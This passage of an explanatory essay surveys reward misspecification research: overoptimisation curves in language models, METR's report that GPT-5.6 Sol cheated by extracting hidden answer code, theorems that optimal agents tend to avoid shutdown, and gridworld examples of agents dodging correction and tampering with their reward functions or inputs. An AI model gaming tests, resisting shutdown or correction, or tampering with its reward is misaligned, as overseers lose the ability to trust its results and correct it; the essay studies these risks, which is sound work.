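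The designer also has to know θ. The experimenters had written both rewards and could calculate this angle, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward can only estimate it, perhaps from the amount of training data or a sample of expensive expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the true return may fall as far as it would with no rule, and if it is too high, training stops sooner than necessary. In large environments, the designer must also estimate visit counts, which is resource-intensive and noisy. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their methods mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

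They also sketch a less wasteful use of the test, in which the designer pauses when a step fails, gathers better information about the true reward, and continues with an improved proxy. If the estimates keep getting more accurate, this procedure provably ends at the optimal policy for the true reward.

### The curve in language models

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to trace the curve would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90% of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Most of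 these language models had 1.2 billion parameters, and a few had 6 billion.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

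best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a governs the early gains, b governs how quickly they erode, and both have different values for the two methods. The peak is where the slope is zero:

best-of-n: a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a/(2b)

reinforcement learning: a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the d of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times. For example, with made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. It returns to its starting level at a KL divergence of 16, which would require choosing the best of about 24 million.

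Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparison data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. The larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Adding a KL penalty to the training reward had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier.

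Random error alone would not produce the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, roughly bell-shaped noise. Only part of each gain in proxy score is then a gain in gold score, about half if the noise varies as much as the gold score does. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

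The experiment used only one kind of task. Its gold model is a stand-in for human judges, so the curves don't measure any gap between what judges approve and what they really want. The experiment also did not train all the way to the proxies' optima. Both formulas predict unlimited loss as d grows, but they were fitted only to the measured range.

Later evidence supports the general shape more strongly than the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

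Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only some share p of those is relevant to a given prompt. A developer who uses the data perfectly can do no better than to find the best relevant response among them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve is not very far above the average. If K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the gain in true reward is at most

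σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If every response is relevant, 1,000 comparisons can support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons the limit is 5.2, only a third higher, so the safe amount of optimisation grows very slowly with the data. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak true reward rose roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted, although log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They only selected or reweighted responses that the original model had written, so they have not shown that the law holds when training changes the model.

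### More capable agents

Developers also get closer to the optimum by using stronger agents. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tests how this affects the true reward in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and in the Atari game *Riverraid*. The study trained neural networks of different sizes on each of nine proxy rewards, with the largest network 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. For five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and for four of these it fell abruptly.

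In one case, results fell abruptly when networks controlling some of the cars in traffic were rewarded for high average speed, although the designers wanted short commutes. Small networks let their cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered them.

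The fifth decline was gradual and more debatable. Larger networks controlled a diabetic patient's blood glucose with less health risk, but they used more insulin. The true reward was the expected cost to a patient who is short of money, so the treatment got worse only if this patient would put cost ahead of health risk.

The other four proxies did not cause this damage as the networks grew. In *Riverraid*, the experimenters rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and counted the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. A few agents found a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive indefinitely without shooting. Under the other *Riverraid* proxy, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training did eventually lower the true reward.

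As in the cleaning agent example, a high correlation between the proxy and the true reward gave no protection. In most of these environments, the two were strongly correlated even under policies that exploited the difference between them. The abrupt falls are a problem for anyone who plans to train until results start to get worse. A developer who tests a small network, sees both rewards improving and then trains a larger one may get a completely different kind of policy. The experimenters tried to detect such policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy, but every detector they tried did little better than guessing on at least one task.

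These results compare separate agents rather than following one agent as it approaches the optimum, and the networks are small by current standards. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold for language models in one coding environment. Visible exploitation of the reward appeared only in models large enough to show, when questioned directly, some ability to predict what the evaluator would accept.

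### Training runs of 2025 and 2026

Many developers now reward language models using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model uses to grade each answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds the familiar rise and fall in true score with this kind of reward. On a harder medical benchmark, the true and proxy scores of a model trained on medical questions rose together at first. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In the same experiment with science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. The reward on the training questions was above 94% in both experiments, so the training record showed no sign of the decline.

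Stopping training when the true reward peaks doesn't help if that reward falls from the start, as it seems to have done for a model trained to answer legal questions in *Better Call Reward* (2026). On 84 held-out questions, the model's accuracy was 50% at step 15 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and got only 4 right that the original had answered incorrectly. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

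One remedy is to keep correcting the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, should add b·d·log k to the final true reward, provided that a and b don't change between rounds. Later results are less encouraging. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict a stronger model's numerical scores and updated it repeatedly. The updates realigned the proxy, but after each one the true reward began to fall again within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. A proxy that also learned from the stronger model's written comments was more robust. Wang and colleagues likewise report in their survey that retraining slows the problem and that each round brings a smaller gain.

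### The gap in a deployed model's test scores

All these experiments compare the proxy with a true reward, which is rarely available outside the laboratory. Test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a cruder indication of how far a score can diverge from the performance it is supposed to reflect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it reported detecting a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

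The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven full working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

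The figures show that a developer who trusted the raw score would have greatly overestimated how much intended work the model was doing. They don't directly measure how results changed as training approached the optimum, because METR ran its own tests on a finished model, and those tests were not the reward that OpenAI used in training.

### When there is no decline, and how bad a decline is

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. The constant doesn't change the ranking, so optimising this proxy does no harm. Citing Khalaf and colleagues (2025), the paper lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation continues: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. For language models,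 *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best responses.

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, one proxy reward can be optimised to any degree without lowering expected true reward. It scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparison data, so a response about which the data provide no information gets the overall average. A policy's expected proxy reward then equals its expected true reward, and raising one raises the other. However, building such a proxy requires correct assumptions about how true rewards are distributed, and ordinary reward models offer no such guarantee.

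When results do get worse, how much they worsen matters as much as whether they do. A policy past its peak may still be better than the one training started with. The medical model lost about 3 points out of 31. The legal model's answers could harm a client who relied on them, but a developer who checked its accuracy would not release it. In a small grid, even a drop from the best possible outcome to the worst is minor because the worst an agent can do there is mild.

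A decline becomes a catastrophe only if the agent can bring about terrible outcomes and people fail to intervene in time. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Marklund and colleagues, also from 2026, in which optimising an objective over a large enough set of outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability. No experiment described here tests that prediction. Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their smooth curves to systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do.

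## Do optimal policies seek power, and does the result need optimality?

Switching off an agent is the simplest way to stop it from doing damage. But an agent that is off usually collects no more reward, so the reward-optimal policy may include preventing people from switching it off. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell have argued more generally that highly intelligent agents will tend to keep themselves running, gather resources and gain control of their surroundings, because these things help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell suspect that the worry comes from picturing machines as people.

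Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* without assuming anything about an agent's drives. They fixed an environment, varied the reward, and asked which actions are optimal for most rewards.

### Counting rewards

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. One switches it off permanently. The other lets it choose one of three rooms, where it will stay forever. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. If we draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore optimal with probability 3/4. With n rooms, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 91% for ten rooms and 99.9% for a thousand.

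Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of a reward function, because designers don't draw rewards at random. If being off has a reward of 10 and the three rooms have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the optimal policy is to shut down. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to a room, which makes staying on optimal. Any four different numbers give the same count. The claim that "most reward functions" favour an action means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action as oppose it.

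The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. An agent that is off can only stay off. If we swap the labels "off" and "room A", this option becomes staying in room A, which is available from the landing, so the landing's options contain a copy of the off state's. If a reward makes shutdown strictly better than staying on, swapping the values of "off" and "room A" makes staying on better. Different rewards remain different after the swap, so the rearrangements of a reward's values that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on.

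This argument doesn't require computing an optimal policy, so it applies to environments too large to solve. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player next to a ghost can die at once or escape and reach thousands of other end states. Most rewards over the game's states make escape optimal, although few of them resemble the game's own score. This result assumes that the agent maximises average reward, so only the places where it can settle matter. When later rewards count for less, the symmetry must also hold along the routes there, and few environments meet that condition.

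Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the return that an optimal policy could collect from a state, averaged over a distribution of rewards:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the optimal return from state s, and E is the average over rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The landing has a power of 3/4, because the agent can choose the best of three rooms from there, and the best of three draws averages 3/4. An agent that goes to the landing is therefore seeking power in the formal sense.

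The option with more power can be optimal for fewer rewards. In one of the paper's small environments, one route keeps three end states within reach and another keeps two of them. With uniform rewards, the first route leads to a power of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, but the second is optimal for two thirds of rewards because the first is a detour to the two end states they share. The theorem about end states also applies to harmless behavior. An optimal robot tends not to idle forever at any particular spot in a room, because there are many other spots. Shutdown is a special case because an agent can't leave that state once it is off, so it can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown altogether.

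### Agents that do not maximise

The results so far concern optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swapping argument applies to any agent that is retargetable, whether or not it maximises reward. Stopping short of the optimum therefore doesn't by itself avoid the problem. In the simplest case, an agent is retargetable if one fixed swap of rewards moves it to the larger set of outcomes whenever it would have chosen the smaller one. The paper also proves that the tendency to favour the larger set grows with the number of options, which the earlier paper had left open. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements of rewards favour the larger set or leave the two tied.

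The four end states show why the decision rule matters so little. Suppose that a rule takes account of how much reward each end state offers but ignores which state it is. Across the 24 rearrangements, the off state has each of the four values equally often, and so does every room. On average, the agent therefore ends up off a quarter of the time under any such rule. With rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the chances of shutdown are:

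| Decision rule | Off is worth 3 | Off is worth 2 | Off is worth 1 | Off is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best end state | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Pick each with probability proportional to e^reward | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 25% |
| Draw two at random, keep the better | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| Pick at random among those worth at least 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
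| Pick at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pick the worst end state | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |

Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for all of these rules. The fourth, satisficing, is a standard model of an agent that settles for "good enough". They also prove the tendency for quantilising, in which the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. If that fraction is one half, the chances here are the same as for satisficing.

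Optimisation changes how closely the agent follows its reward. If designers make shutdown the most rewarding outcome, the maximiser shuts down every time, the second agent in the table 64% of the time, and the satisficer half the time. If they undervalue shutdown by mistake, the maximiser never shuts down, but some of the weaker agents occasionally do. A suboptimal agent is less sensitive to its reward, whether that reward is good or bad, but the average is unchanged.

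These agents are odd, though, because they may choose a poor end state but always reach the one they choose. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose that an agent has five actions and dies unless it takes a particular one. If it chooses its action at random, it dies with probability 4/5, even though surviving makes more outcomes possible than dying does. A half-trained agent that behaves like the random steerer does not have the tendency to survive.

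Changing the reward can't redirect an agent to options it never finds. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2015, doesn't explore well enough to learn to leave the first room, so rewards for objects elsewhere have no effect on what it learns. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword, and the first room contains a key. The trained agent stays in the first room if the key is worth more, but leaves to get the sword if we swap the two rewards. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can probably find far more of the level, and Turner and Tadepalli consider it more retargetable for that reason. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train agents for many different tasks.

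Limited ability can also change what counts as power for an agent. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket. Under a formula that assumes optimal play, anyone who can afford a ticket therefore has the power to win. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. Under this definition, an agent that knows only some of the routes may gain power by going where an optimal agent would lose it. Such an agent still tries to keep open the options it knows how to use.

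So if an agent chooses among outcomes and is competent enough to reach them, stopping training short of the optimum does not by itself remove its tendency to avoid shutdown. Stopping so early that the agent can't reach those outcomes does remove it, but the agent then also can't do useful work that requires the same skills. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents were harmless in this respect only because they could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay running against their designers' wishes.

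No theorem establishes when in training the tendency appears. Turner and Tadepalli expect, but do not prove, that an algorithm whose policies approach optimal ones will show it after some finite amount of training. They also say their results would not apply to a system whose decisions can't be retargeted, such as one that always takes the same action. The matching chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), limits its warning to "highly retargetable" training procedures.

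### Goals learned in training

Training shapes an agent's behaviour with one particular reward, not an arbitrary one, and the agent may learn something different from that reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the theorem to this case. They assume the agent learns a goal, which they model as a reward function of its own. The training-compatible goals are all the reward functions for which the agent's actions in training were optimal.

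Their example is CoinRun, a game where the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training does not constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited. Suppose the agent arrives in a new situation from which it can reach only such states, and one available action shuts it down. Any rearrangement of those states' rewards leaves the goal compatible with training, so the swapping argument applies again. If the agent can keep returning to n of the reachable states, and it returns often enough, then for any compatible goal, at least n/(n + 1) of the rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown or leave the two choices tied.

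"Often enough" depends on the discount factor. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown reward once, so another state with the same reward per visit is worth more only if its discounted number of visits exceeds one. Suppose the agent reaches a state on its tenth step and can return every ten steps after that. The discounted number of visits is γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰). This is about 0.6 when γ = 0.9, which is too few, and about 1.6 when γ = 0.95, which is enough. The theorem also requires nonnegative rewards. If every state except shutdown carried a penalty, ending the run immediately would be optimal.

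Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions as simplifications that they would like others to relax. They also list the assumptions that states and actions are finite in number, that the agent learns a goal at all, that the goal is drawn at random from the compatible ones, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state from training. The last condition is demanding. A cleaning agent that finds the hall door open for the first time can still go back to the rooms it knows, so the theorem does not cover this case.

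The theorem still assumes optimality, but it assumes that in the new situation the agent is optimal for the goal it learned, which may not be the designers' reward. An agent can therefore converge completely in training, fall far short of the optimum for its training reward once deployed, and still avoid shutdown. If the assumptions hold, measuring how far the agent falls short on that reward reveals little about whether it will let people switch it off.

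### Whether a count is a prediction

The most immediate objection is that designers choose rewards with care. Turner and colleagues concede that, although one should expect an arbitrary reward to favour seeking power under the conditions of their theorems without prior information, designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify. That may be true, but their theorems don't establish it. A designer who sets a reward of 10 for being off gets an agent that shuts down, even though the 18 rearrangements of that reward would have kept it running.

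The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the rearrangements of his values favour a crime. But his upbringing could not easily have given him the rearranged values, so this proportion doesn't show that he is lucky to be law-abiding. Adding more crimes increases the proportion of bad rearrangements without making him more dangerous. Thorstad argues that the same holds for an agent that can learn values and trains in a reasonably well-chosen environment.

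Krakovna and Kramar's model gives a partial answer. In the model, good training fixes an agent's values only for the situations that training covers, and the rewards of unseen states can be arranged in any way. But someone who has learned not to rob old ladies has also learned something about blackmail. Whether the answer works therefore depends on how training generalises.

The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad proposes replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states which the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If nine sheep-counting states replace the off state in the three-room example, they make up nine of the twelve end states, so three quarters of the rearrangements favour retiring to Dreamland. Designers can therefore remove the danger by adding harmless states, if the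 count is a good guide to the agent's behaviour. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all nine states as equivalent to being off, the count was never a good guide.

The second answer seems right, and it suggests counting only differences that can affect the reward. The example with the key and the sword does this, because its reward depends on which items the agent holds, and the argument swaps the values of two items instead of rearranging rewards over every possible screen. Counting this way deals with Dreamland, but the result then depends on which features of the world affect the reward. Those features come from designers and training, and we have no reason to treat them as arbitrary.

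Turner later rejected this use of the theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's example of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are about 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Almost all functions that fit the training problems do badly on the rest. If training picked one of these functions at random, that function would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering a new problem correctly. But real networks do learn to add, so the fact that most functions have some property doesn't imply that training will find one that has it.

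The essay mainly disputes the claim that language models will probably come to scheme against their developers, but in a footnote Turner lists his two power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". The addition example particularly undermines the assumption that a learned goal is a random draw from the compatible ones. CoinRun is also evidence against this assumption. The agent learned a goal its designers had not intended, but running to the end of the level is a simple extension of what it did in training and looks nothing like a random assignment of rewards to unseen states.

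Turner suggests that a sound version of the argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible network parameters leads to each kind of behaviour. Researchers don't yet understand that space well enough to do this. In an online discussion of his work, a critic had told him that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided, because the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably involve being born with vast knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note to the exchange saying that the critic had been right and that not listening had made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were informative about goals inside an agent. Using them this way requires evidence about which goals training produces.

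The essay's argument excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. A reader asked about training an agent on outcomes in rich environments for so long that it learns to pursue outcomes in general. Turner wrote, "You train for agency, you might well get agency," and agreed that this could be a very bad idea, though not one that obviously leads to disaster.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a reply that doesn't rely on counting. It argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, because a policy with such a goal would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and so earn high reward. This explains how a bad goal could survive training, but not why the agent would acquire it, since a policy with good goals would earn the same reward for the same behaviour.

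### From keeping options open to taking control

Even an agent that avoids shutdown may not threaten anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense takes power from others. Their sense of power is also broader than the everyday one. It suggests, for example, that an optimal robot tends not to smash a vase immediately, because that would reduce its options. As Thorstad points out, an agent whose only goal is to save the whales has more power in this sense when it is better placed to save them.

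Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He would find money useful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must show that an agent lacks such concerns or gives them too little weight. The theorems do not show this, because they do not specify the agent's goals.

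Optimality does matter here. Scruples can restrain a person even if nobody has listed them, but an optimal policy gives weight only to what its reward includes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation drives everything the proxy omits to its minimum. If a reward leaves out people's control over their own affairs, and that control competes with something the reward includes, the optimal policy will sacrifice that control. A suboptimal policy might retain habits from training that restrain it, but the counting arguments don't settle whether it would.

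The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also examined the formal case. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may well favour choices that preserve options, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. Disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep an option without making it as secure as possible. For instance, it might decline to switch itself off but not take over the power grid to stop others from switching it off. Gallow concludes that a worrying form of power-seeking follows only with more substantial assumptions about what the agents want. One such assumption would be that an agent wants to protect a reward it has tampered with.

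Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), where he defends a qualified form of instrumental convergence but doubts how much it can predict. In many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by any notion of power that could be useful for almost any goal. If one action gains the agent money and another gains it a well-equipped laboratory, neither set of possibilities need contain a copy of the other, and the theorems do not favour either action. Tarsney argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with total control could have both the money and the laboratory, so total control clearly ranks above either one. If he is right, testing an agent only on choices like the one between money and a laboratory will give weak evidence about what it would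 do with a chance of near-absolute power.

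## When is tampering with the reward the optimal policy?

In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions can change the state but not the rule that turns states into rewards. In practice, a program calculates the reward from sensor readings or human ratings and stores it in computer memory, and this equipment is part of the same world as the agent. Reward tampering means changing the equipment, or the information it receives, to increase the recorded reward.

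Tampering can be optimal only if two conditions hold. First, some sequence of the agent's actions must be able to affect the process that computes the reward. A chess program that can only make legal moves in a simulated game has no such sequence. Second, the agent's objective must count the reward that this process gives after the change. An agent that scores all its plans with a protected copy of the original reward doesn't meet this condition. Even when both conditions hold, tampering must yield more reward than doing the task. If the reward is already at its maximum in every state, the agent gains nothing by tampering.

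Theorists studied reward tampering well before any system was capable of it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave a mathematically idealised agent a "delusion box", which let it alter its own inputs as it liked. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this input tampering from reward function tampering, which changes the program that turns information about the world into a number. The cleaning agent would be tampering with its reward function if it reprogrammed its sensor to report a spotless house whatever it saw, and with its input if it taped a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. Tipping out a bin in order to tidy up the rubbish would be specification gaming rather than tampering, because the sensor and its program would be working as intended.

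### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step, the reward is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d and r are each +1 or −1. The user intends d to be +1 and r to be −1, but the program starts with the two values the wrong way round. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both values. The grid also contains two switches, one for d and one for r, and stepping on a switch reverses the sign of its value. The user assumes that the agent will neither avoid being corrected nor step on the switches.

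Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. An agent that accepts the correction and brings in only the diamond earns 1 per step. An agent that avoids the user and brings in the two rocks earns 2. An agent that avoids the user, steps on the switch for d and brings in everything earns 3. This last policy is optimal if the run is long enough for the higher reward to make up for the extra walking, but it earns −1 per step under the reward the user intended.

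Stopping short of the optimum would not have solved the problem here. The policy that earns 2 also interferes with the reward by keeping the user from correcting it, and it does even worse than the optimal policy on the intended reward, at −2 per step. An agent with no skill might step on the switches by accident.

### Which incentives remain

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out what an agent could gain by influencing. In these diagrams, an arrow runs from each quantity to those it can directly affect. Designers want the agent to raise its reward through the route action → state → reward. If the agent can change its reward function, there is a second route, action → reward function → reward. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if it lies on a route from one of the agent's actions to its reward. The diagrams can therefore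 prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow shows only that one quantity may depend on another.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to remove the second route. At each step, the agent predicts the future states that a plan would lead to and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. If S is the state and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, the two objectives at step k are:

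standard agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

current-reward agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

The agent can't influence Θₖ, because the present settings were in place before it chose its action. If its reward function currently favours rocks, it gains nothing by switching to one that favours both rocks and diamonds, since it would judge the result by the number of rocks. Everitt, Filan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their conclusion as saying that self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function, but dangerous if it uses whatever function it will have by then.

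An agent that is harmless in this sense can still be hard to correct. Its actions can affect its reward indirectly, by changing its later reward function and therefore its later actions and the states they lead to. If an agent that currently favours rocks foresees that the user will change its reward function and that it will then remove the rocks, it can get more rocks by preventing the change. In the grid, this agent has no incentive to inflate its reward, so it leaves the switches alone, but it avoids the user to protect its faulty reward function and gathers rocks.

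Designers can remove this second incentive by having the agent plan as if its present reward function will govern all its future actions, even though it won't. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the switches. In the example, it meets the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from an accident. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that existing algorithms differ in whether they plan for changes to the reward function. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally do so, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may naturally ignore such changes.

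The proofs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world, not its own settings. For the agent that plans for changes, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. These assumptions may fail. For example, an agent that can show its reward function to others might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

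The agent could also treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. In the grid, this agent goes straight to the user to find out what to gather. However, it may have an incentive to seek more information through unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation, and it may ignore a valid correction if its designers gave it a poor model of how people make corrections. The agent could instead optimise the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. This removes the incentive to influence the user, but the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

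### Faking the inputs

None of this stops an agent from feeding false observations to a reward function that it leaves intact. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can also add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. With four fake diamonds in view, the agent can walk to the goal area and earn 4 per step without moving any real ones. Scoring the future with the current reward function makes no difference, because that function also counts the fake diamonds.

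If the agent and the reward function share a camera, fake images deprive the agent of information it may need, which gives it some reason to keep the view clear. The incentive to tamper is stronger if they have separate cameras, because the agent can fake the reward function's images and still see through its own camera.

Bill Hibbard's 2012 remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its observations. An agent that has covered its lens with pictures of diamonds can still predict that there will be no diamonds when the pictures come off, so a reward based on its beliefs would not rise. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's experience can show whether it has done the task. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may be able to game it by acquiring those beliefs. Everitt and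 colleagues leave open how easily people could design or train such a reward function.

Designers could also base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, they could reward the agent only if it steps up, steps right and then stops, which gets the diamond without tampering. A reward of this kind exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. But a designer who already knows that policy could program it directly, so this result has little practical use.

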